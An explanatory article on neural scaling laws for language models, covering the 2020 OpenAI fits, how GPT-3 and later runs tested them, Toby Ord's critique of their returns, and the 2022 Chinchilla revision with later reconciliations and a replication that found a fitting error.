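# Extending neural scaling laws over many years: what the early fits measured and how extrapolations have fared

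## What a scaling law is and what extending one assumes

A neural scaling law is an equation, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's prediction error to the resources used to build it. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, those resources are the size of the model, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used in training. Researchers train a series of small and medium-sized models, plot each one's error against its size or training computation, and find that the points lie close to a simple curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, published the best-known early set of these curves in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

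People care about the curves because they can extend them. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once. A forecast made from cheap runs is therefore useful. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers and investors now rely on scaling laws for major investment decisions. Other people extend the same curves much further, to forecast what AI systems will be able to do and by when, but those forecasts go beyond what the curves alone show.

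### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their training text averaged 1.4 tokens per word. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

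Loss measures how badly the predictions turn out. Take the probability that the model gave to the correct token, take the natural logarithm, drop the minus sign, and average the result over text that the model did not train on. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A model that spread its bets evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats per token. A loss of 3 nats means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 nats means about 14%. (The full name for this quantity is cross-entropy.)

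Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Two make the prediction, and four work out how to correct the parameters. So a model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Older papers often use PF-days. One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so this run takes about 1.4 PF-days.

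### What a small exponent means

The curve is a power law, a relation of the form y = a·x^b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope b. These results are therefore usually drawn on a log-log plot, where steps of equal length along an axis multiply the quantity by the same factor. Loss falls as compute grows, so the slope is negative, though papers usually quote it without the minus sign.

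The 2020 fit gave an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, then ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or 1,048,576, times the compute, because (2^20)^(−0.05) = 1/2. The sequence below starts from an arbitrary loss of 3 nats.

| Compute, relative to the first model | Loss (nats per token) | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
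|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 0.18 |

Each step along these seven points costs ten times as much as the step before and brings a slightly smaller improvement. If the first model cost a thousand dollars to train, the last one costs a billion. On a log-log plot the points form a perfectly straight line with even spacing, which is easy to misread as steady progress.

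In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, an exponent of 0.05 means that the compute required rises as the twentieth power of the accuracy desired. He also argues that the apparent steepness of the line in the famous graphs carries no information, because the horizontal axes cover many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the vertical axes cover about half of one, and both are stretched to fill the frame. Ord told 80,000 Hours in an interview that developers have already halved the loss once by increasing compute a millionfold, that the next halving would take another millionfold increase, and that with the one after that "probably it's game over".

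The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves open whether the extra compute is worthwhile. Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 19%, yet he grants that each of those jumps was a very perceptible leap. Apparently a reduction of that size can matter a good deal, at least in that range.

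### The floor under the loss

A second obstacle to repeatedly halving the loss is that text is not fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", the next word might be tea, coffee or soup, and even a perfect model would have to divide its probability among them, so the loss has a floor. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out the standard reasoning that the loss is the sum of the text's entropy, meaning its inherent unpredictability, and a term for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The mismatch can shrink to zero, which would leave the loss equal to the entropy.

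Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call the floor the irreducible loss and everything above it the reducible loss. With a floor E, the law becomes

L = E + K·C^(−κ)

where K and κ are constants to fit. Only the reducible part, L − E, now makes a straight line on a log-log plot; the total loss bends as it nears E. The 2020 language fits by Kaplan and colleagues had no floor term. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) lists several later papers that added one to get a better fit.

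Hoffmann and colleagues write the same idea in terms of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model too small for its data cannot fully represent most of what it is trained on. A model too large for its data has parameters that training never properly sets. The law in compute alone follows from this formula only if developers split every compute budget between parameters and data in the way that minimizes loss, which is what "compute-optimal" means. A developer who uses all the extra compute to train a larger model will get a higher loss than that law predicts.

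The floor has little effect on the predicted loss inside the range of the measurements but a large effect outside it. The curve in the table and an invented rival with a floor of 1.5 nats and an exponent of 0.10 both start at 3 nats with the same slope. At ten times the compute they give 2.67 and 2.69 nats, a gap about as large as the variation in loss that Kaplan and colleagues estimate between runs with different random seeds (roughly 0.02 nats). At a million times the compute they give 1.50 and 1.88. A wide range of measurements helps to tell such curves apart, since the gap is already 0.06 nats at a hundred times the compute, but researchers still have to choose the functional form (the type of equation) before fitting. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the common parametric formula for loss often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical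 support.

No one has measured the floor for language either. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate even with results from GPT-3, then the largest of their models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte, a different unit for the same kind of quantity. The best reference model in its test, Kimi-K2-Base, reaches 0.638. The working value is itself extrapolated from the losses of public models.

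### Three ways of using a fitted curve

Interpolation means reading the curve between measured points. It is the safest use of the curve because a wrong functional form causes little error there.

Extrapolating in compute means using the fitted curve to predict the loss of runs larger than any in the fit. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) offers a small example, using an unusual type of network whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The researchers fitted a curve at four compute budgets and then trained one model with ten times the largest budget. The curve predicted a loss of 2.74 nats, and the model's actual loss was 2.76. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by about 0.3 nats in that range, so a miss of 0.02 is a good result, although it comes from a single run one order of magnitude beyond the fit.

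A scaling law's equation does not include time. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, calls the classical law static because it gives the compute needed to reach a certain loss but not when anyone will have that compute. Predicting a date therefore requires a second trend from another source.

### From a calendar year to a capability

A forecast such as "by 2030, AI systems will be able to do X" has to relate the calendar year to compute, compute to loss, and loss to capability. Scaling laws fit only the relationship between compute and loss.

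The same scaling law can imply different timelines, because the growth of compute over time depends on money, chips, electricity and research. Ord, relying on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, says training compute grows about fourfold a year; Bengio and colleagues say fivefold. The millionfold increase that halves the loss takes ten years at the first rate and about eight and a half at the second. Ord also cites an estimate that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If that holds, fourfold growth in compute becomes twelvefold effective growth, and halving the loss takes between five and six years.

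These growth rates are not guaranteed to continue. Bengio and colleagues think that growth at the current pace is technically feasible until around 2030, but warn that companies may cut back sharply if their spending fails to bring in revenue. Lu gives an equation for the case where the yearly budget of physical resources stays flat. With his exponent of 0.063, 86% of the original reducible loss remains after ten years if efficiency never improves, and 75% remains if efficiency doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law for computer chips. These gains are modest for a decade, which suggests that much of the recent pace of improvement has come from spending.

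Translating loss into capability is harder because capability has no agreed unit. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk repeats the figure of 11% lower loss for ten times the compute, but concedes that it is difficult to say what this means for how powerful a model is. Kaplan and colleagues also left the question open, comparing the smooth loss curve to economic growth, whose steady total doesn't show which technologies produced it. Capabilities can also arrive abruptly, with no sign in the loss curve beforehand. Bengio and colleagues cite the addition of large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew.

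### What is in dispute

Few people dispute that the curves fit the data they were fitted to reasonably well. The disagreements are about what lies beyond.

One assumption is that the curve continues. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of bending at the upper end of their measurements, but they knew the trend must flatten eventually and said that without a solid theory it is difficult to know when their laws can be trusted. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues observed slight curvature. Bengio and colleagues report that the relationship has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but they call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

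People who expect the curve to continue can still disagree about whether it leads to the capabilities they care about. A flattening loss does not rule those capabilities out. When Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generation models to classify images, classification kept improving with model size even after the original loss had come close to its floor. This gives some support to people who expect useful gains from the last small reductions in loss, but it is only one task, in images. Ord raises the possibility that real-world value might grow much faster than the technical measures do, but nobody has fitted a curve to it.

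A scaling law describes one way of building and training models, which may not stay in use for as long as the extrapolation runs. Lu argues that the laws have held through many changes of hardware, numerical precision and architecture because the compute in the equation stands for an abstract amount of work, which engineers keep finding more efficient ways to perform. Ord agrees that improvements so far have raised efficiency without changing the exponent. But he points out that people learn from far less text than language models do, which suggests that some other method might scale much better. If someone found it, the existing curves could remain accurate for the old method but be of little use for forecasting AI.

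## The 2020 OpenAI fit: what was measured and over what range

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Kaplan and colleagues cite two papers from 2001, by Banko and Brill and by Goodman, that found power laws in such curves. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues found power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For German-to-English translation, they fitted a power law plus a constant to each model separately. Two of these fits, with exponents of 0.360 and 0.300, matched the data to within 0.6%. At those exponents, ten times the data removes 50% to 56% of the error above the constant.

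Because developers also have to decide how large a model to build, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted error as a function of both model size and data size in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). Rosenfeld's later *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the function fitted image and language tasks well and extrapolated accurately, although the power laws appeared only in some regions of the error surface.

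Kaplan and colleagues published their laws on 23 January 2020. They studied only language. They also fitted a law for compute, which most long-range forecasts rely on.

### What went into the fit

All the training text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team kept only links with at least three karma (Reddit's score for a post), as a rough filter for pages people found worth reading. The collection held about 23 billion tokens, of which the team set aside 660 million for testing. Nearly all the models were transformers, the type of network GPT-3 uses. The loss is an average over passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 730 words, so the laws describe how well transformers predict fairly short stretches of web text.

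The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, which are the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left these out because nearly all the networks then fell on one curve, whereas networks with different numbers of layers had fallen on different curves when embeddings were counted. But a table for 50,257 tokens has at least 50,257 entries, so the "768-parameter" model had more than 50,000 parameters in total. Including embeddings shrinks the range of model sizes from six orders of magnitude to fewer than five.

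The standard training schedule was 250,000 updates of about half a million tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the dataset. For the largest model, this comes to about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 14 PF-days, which is roughly the upper end of the measured range.

Within this setting, the results held across network shapes and kinds of text. A network of six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar size. Loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text was slightly higher than on WebText2, but the gap stayed nearly constant as both fell, which makes the reliance on a single collection less worrying. The type of network made more difference. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers near the start of a passage but fell behind later in it.

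### Three laws

| Bottleneck | Fitted law (loss in nats per token) | Range of the fit | Effect of a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | six orders of magnitude | 16% lower | about 9,100-fold |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | just over two | 20% lower | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute, C_min, in PF-days | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C_min)^0.050 | eight | 11% lower | about 1,000,000-fold |

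Each law holds only when the other resources are plentiful. For the parameter law, the team trained models on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. For the data law, they trained one network of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of the text. The compute law uses the best model size for each compute budget.

The large number in each formula is the amount of that resource at which the loss would be 1 nat. It has no deeper meaning because it changes with how the text is split into tokens, and people extrapolate the exponents instead.

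The data law was fitted over a much narrower range than the eight orders of magnitude for compute. The portions of text ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion, a factor of about a thousand. At the smallest size, the model got through the whole dataset in 40 updates, and an equation that the team fitted to model size and data together failed there. This is presumably why they claim just over two orders of magnitude for data rather than three.

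C_min is partly an estimate. A batch is the text that a model processes between two updates of its parameters. Large batches save time but waste some compute, and the team had used the same batch size for most runs. So they calculated how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches, and fitted the law to the results. Without this correction the exponent is 0.057 instead of 0.050. They also derived an exponent from their other fits and got 0.054. These small differences matter, because halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute at 0.057, 380,000 times at 0.054 and a million times at 0.050. Kaplan and colleagues recommend the corrected law for prediction.

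"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" lists a caveat that bears directly on its compute law. The best learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, depends on how long training will last. Short runs might do better with a higher rate, which the team did not try. The paper's recipe for using compute efficiently relies on such runs, since it involves stopping training early, at a loss about 10% above what the model would eventually reach.

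### Where the laws contradict each other

The three laws cannot all continue indefinitely, partly because the loss has a floor. In their paper, Kaplan and colleagues also worked through a second problem that does not depend on the floor.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated how a developer should divide a growing compute budget, C, between model size and training text. In its fits, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as roughly C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues revised this split two years later.

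A larger model needs more text, however, or it will overfit, learning quirks of its training data that do not carry over to new text. The fits for parameters and data imply that the text should grow as N^0.74 to prevent this. Since N grows as C^0.73, the text should grow as C^0.54, which is twice the recipe's exponent. The recipe cannot use more new text for the same model size and compute, because it already assumes that the model never sees the same text twice.

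The slow growth of the text also limits the loss. If D grows as C^0.27, then by the data law the lowest achievable loss falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.095), or about C^(−0.026). The compute law has the loss falling as C^(−0.050). On a log-log plot these are two straight lines, and the compute line starts higher but drops faster, so it must eventually pass below the other. Putting the published constants into both laws gives these values:

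| Compute (PF-days) | Training tokens under the recipe | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss under the data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.33 nats, but under the data law no model trained on that much text could get below 1.49. At least one of the laws must fail before that point. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws cross at about 10^4 PF-days (about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP), with a model of about 10^12 parameters and a loss of about 1.7 nats.

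"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" warns that the figures could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, and the two sets of constants it gives support that warning. The table above uses the values for text from the paper's appendix, where 1 PF-day corresponds to 2 × 10^10 tokens and the exponent is 0.27. The main text gives 4 × 10^10 tokens and 0.26. With the main text's values, the crossing moves to about 10^5 PF-days and 1.5 nats.

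It is less clear what would happen at the crossing. The obvious interpretation is that the laws break down there or earlier. The team also conjectured, more boldly, that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models of small images. They pointed out that two straight trend lines with different slopes must cross. Changing the exponent for the best model size by just 5% moves the crossing point a long way. They guessed that larger models learn more from each token, until training is so efficient that the compute curve bends and follows the data curve.

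Their guess seems more plausible than the conjecture about entropy, because the position of the crossing depends on how much text the recipe uses for a given compute budget, and the entropy of language does not. If the text grew as C^0.5, the data law would fall as C^(−0.0475), almost parallel to the compute law, and the crossing would move enormously far away.

### GPT-3 as a test of the line

Kaplan and colleagues exaggerated when they described the crossing as "still many orders of magnitude away in both compute and model size". It was at about 700 times the compute of their largest standard run and about 670 times the parameters of their largest model, just under three orders of magnitude away in each case.

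Four months later, OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the paper's calculation, training took 3,640 PF-days of compute, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. This is a little over a third of the compute at the predicted crossing, and well within the prediction's margin of error.

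GPT-3 was the largest of eight models, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters. The team plotted the loss of all eight against compute during training, together with six smaller models with as few as 100,000 parameters. The trend from the earlier paper continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure". Later in the paper, they concede that the curve may bend slightly.

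Henighan and colleagues later reported a fit to the GPT-3 results with an exponent of 0.048 instead of 0.050. The two laws are hard to tell apart at GPT-3's compute, where the old one gives a loss of 1.76 nats and the new one 1.73. They diverge when extrapolated far enough, because halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times the compute with the new exponent and about a million times with the old.

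This is a good result for an extrapolation of two orders of magnitude. It tests the slope better than the constants, because OpenAI changed several things between the original fit and GPT-3. About 60% of GPT-3's training mix was filtered text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and only 22% was WebText2. The passages were 2,048 tokens long, twice the earlier length. Kaplan and colleagues had found that tokens late in a passage are easier to predict, so longer passages alone should lower the average loss somewhat. All eight models also trained on 300 billion tokens regardless of size, although the compute law describes models trained with the best split between model size and training data for each compute budget.

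These differences also make the slight bend hard to interpret. Henighan and colleagues caution that the largest language models were still improving when training stopped, so a departure from the trend in model size may not be meaningful.

The same question came up with Gopher, a large model from DeepMind. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the loss follows a nearly straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher, which is much larger, clearly departs from it. The researchers could not say whether Gopher needed more training or the law itself was failing at that size. The result also depended on the text, as the line seemed to hold on PG-19, a collection of old books, but was far off on a set of article summaries. *From Approximation to Emergence* reasonably concludes that a scaling law is a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions can produce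 different slopes.

Developers have since gone far past the predicted crossing. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 580 times the compute at which the 2020 laws contradict each other. Epoch AI warns that this estimate rests largely on xAI's often vague public statements. Even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 is still beyond the upper end of the range that Kaplan and colleagues allowed for the crossing.

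The warning applied to one recipe for dividing compute. A run that uses much more text per parameter meets the data limit at a different point, so Grok 4 does not show that the warning was mistaken. The 2020 compute law is still unreliable for a run of that size. It gives a loss of about 1.2 nats, far below the 1.7 at which "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that the law will fail.

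### Ord's objection and two replies

In *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord argues that these laws, which inspired a rush to build larger models, describe very poor returns. He derives that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, measured as the reciprocal of the loss. By the same measure, the data required grows as roughly the 11th power and the parameters as roughly the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that the powers they have in mind are rarely above three. He also objects to the graphs' stretched axes. If both axes of the compute graph had the same scale, a slope of 0.05 would be a nearly flat line, tilted by about three degrees.

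Ord is right about the graphs, but the paper itself is less misleading, because Kaplan and colleagues give the exponents and write that power laws mean diminishing returns.

The paper contains a thought experiment about whether total loss is the right thing to measure. Suppose someone attaches a string of random tokens to every passage. No model can predict random tokens, so every model's loss rises by the same amount, say 3 nats. A model that would have improved from 2.0 to 1.8 nats now improves from 5.0 to 4.8. It has learned just as much about language, but its loss has fallen by 4% instead of 10%. Ord's measure of accuracy has the same defect, because it is calculated from total loss.

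Ordinary text is partly unpredictable, which has the same effect as the random string. Kaplan and colleagues therefore suggest that the distance from the floor may be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in that distance could represent a large gain in quality. If the floor were 1.5 nats, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.8 would close 40% of the remaining distance.

Subtracting the floor changes the exponents considerably, at least for images, where Henighan and colleagues estimated it. The reducible loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.10 for images of 32 by 32 pixels and 0.19 for images of 8 by 8. Halving it therefore takes about 1,000 times the compute for the larger images and about 40 times for the smaller ones, compared with the million times implied by Ord's 20th power. Images may not behave like text, and nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for language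 without a measured floor. The reply therefore casts doubt on Ord's 20th power, but his broader point still holds, because a thousandfold increase in compute for each halving would still be expensive.

The other reply is that a model's abilities can change in ways that a smooth loss curve doesn't show. Kaplan and colleagues summarized this idea as "more is different". It was a conjecture when they wrote it, and Brown and colleagues soon reported fairly smooth gains with size on many tasks, though not all. The loss curve still does not guarantee that a further reduction in loss will bring anything of interest.

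Ord attributes the enthusiasm for these curves among people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both at OpenAI in 2020, mostly to economics. Training was still cheap enough that a large company could pay thousands of times more, and a system that could do much of the work people now do might be worth the expense even at a terrible rate of return.

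## The 2022 Chinchilla revision: how the fitted slope changed

Under the 2020 fit, most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should instead grow at about the same rate. The best number of parameters grows with compute as C^0.73 in the 2020 fit, whereas in the 2022 fit both parameters and text grow as roughly C^0.50. The gap widens as compute increases. With a thousand times the compute, the 2020 fit gives a model 155 times larger and 6.5 times as much text, while the 2022 fit increases both by about 32 times.

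Both slopes came from straight lines fitted to measurements. The 2020 line covered many orders of magnitude but was still a poor guide to the next two or three.

### What developers built under the 2020 rule

According to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, the 2020 rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and of several models after it. Over the next two years the largest models grew quickly, while the amount of text they trained on hardly changed. Hoffmann and colleagues list the main ones, with their own model in the last row:

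| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on slightly less text. The 2022 estimates put the compute-optimal training set for a model of GPT-3's size at about 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times what GPT-3 was trained on.

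Developers did not follow the 2020 rule exactly, though. It seems to have guided the direction of scaling more than the specific model sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the rule as N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 for parameters and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27 for tokens. At Gopher's budget of C = 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, these formulas give about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues inferred a smaller model from the same 2020 fits, and extrapolating from their figure gives about 480 billion parameters. Gopher had 280 billion, fewer than either estimate.

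### Four hundred runs and one expensive test

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best way to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens.

One method was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and note which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave an exponent of 0.50 for parameters.

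Another method was to fix the compute budget and vary the model size. Models that are too small or too large for the budget have higher loss, so a plot of loss against size is U-shaped. The team fitted a parabola to this curve at each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and took its lowest point as the best size. They found that the best size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49.

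They also fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses. A developer with a fixed budget can buy more parameters only by giving up tokens. The loss is lowest where a small shift either way gains nothing, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining that with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5. The fitted values were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which put the exponent for parameters at 0.46.

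The result did not depend much on the type of training text. The valley method gave 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code.

The team first ran a small direct comparison, training one model of each recommended size with 10^21 FLOP. The 2.8-billion-parameter model ended with a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model, the size given by the 2020 rule. Their estimates put the best size for Gopher's budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so for a larger test they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

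Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test documents. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On tasks from BIG-bench, another broad test, it scored 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also took much less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in using a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and slightly different tokens. It saw more than four times as much text, which raises the chance that some test passages were in its training data, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on the Pile. These differences are too small to reconcile the result with the old rule, which implied that Gopher, with four times the parameters, should have won easily. The two large runs show that Gopher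 was too big, but two runs at one compute budget can't determine a slope. The evidence for 0.50 comes from the smaller runs.

### Why the slopes differed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the change in slope to the learning-rate schedule, a sensible explanation that two later groups tested and found to account for little of the change. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and a run reaches its best loss only once the rate has come down. The 2020 team used the same long schedule for every model and recorded losses partway through. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss, so the 2020 data understated what shorter training can achieve.

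Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point instead to how the 2020 team counted parameters. It had left out the embeddings, whereas DeepMind counted everything. Pearce and Song approximate the relation between the two counts as

total = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters without embeddings. The formula gives these values:

| Parameters without embeddings | Total parameters | Share in embeddings |
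|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 5% |

From the first row to the second, the 2020 count rises tenfold while the whole model grows only 3.5-fold. Someone using that count will think the best model size grows much faster than it does.

To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the 2022 loss formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range of the 2020 study. They then fitted a power law to size and compute, both measured without embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with corrected ones, close to the original 0.73, even though the formula that generated the data has an exponent of about 0.5. They call this a local slope, because the true relation in these units is a curve whose slope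 settles at about 0.5 once models are large enough for the embeddings to be negligible.

Experiments with very small models are consistent with this. Pearce and Song trained five models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports the same contrast for two-layer networks, with parameters and text growing nearly equally when embeddings are counted and an exponent of 0.742 when they are not.

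Porian and colleagues took a more laborious route. They reproduced the 2020 setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The exponent for parameters fell at each step:

| Setup, with each change added to those before | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 setup reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
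| Count the cost of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The table starts above 0.73 because the raw exponent in the 2020 study was 0.88. The team then lowered the exponent to 0.73 with a calculated correction for batch size.

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates the total by about 10% for the larger models in this set and about 90% for the smallest.

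Warmup is the opening period of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 study it lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model size. On a small compute budget, the best run would have ended before warmup did. Small models therefore had to train on extra text to finish warmup. This made the best amount of text look too large for small budgets, and made it appear to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

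The batches of half a million tokens were also a problem, because small models got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size. In this final version they did not decay the learning rate, and the exponent was still about 0.5. Pearce and Song also found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

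The two accounts overlap, since the last layer has about as many parameters as the token embeddings and designers often use a single table for both. The parameter counting explains nearly all of the gap in Pearce and Song's simulation but less than half in Porian and colleagues' experiments. The experiments are probably the better guide to how much each cause contributed. The simulation assumes that the 2022 formula holds for models about a hundred times smaller than any DeepMind trained, and it starts from the 2020 exponent after the batch-size correction, which had already removed part of the gap.

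On either account, the errors are largest in small models and shrink as models grow. They therefore tilt the fitted line, and any extrapolation from it, without making the points scatter. Porian and colleagues' reproduction of the 2020 setup fits a power law almost perfectly, with R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.998. The corrected version fits no better, so the 2020 team could not have detected the wrong slope from the closeness of the fit.

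### An error inside the revision

The 2022 paper's third method gave an exponent of 0.46, with a reported range of 0.454 to 0.455, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.50 and 0.49 from the other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked this method in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 runs from a figure in the 2022 paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. They dropped five outliers and fitted the same formula.

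| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α, for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β, for tokens | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |

The new constants fit the recovered data much better and agree with DeepMind's other two methods. At Chinchilla's scale, they imply an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the 20 DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

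Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the reported one would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval is about 50 times wider. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. The program adjusts the constants until the error stops falling by a noticeable amount, but the team had given it the average error over all the runs instead of the sum, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller. The program also stopped early each time the team refitted resampled data to estimate the uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the result looked extremely precise.

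Rounding added to the problem. The published paper gives β as 0.28, while the more exact 0.2849 appears only in comments in the paper's source files. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%.

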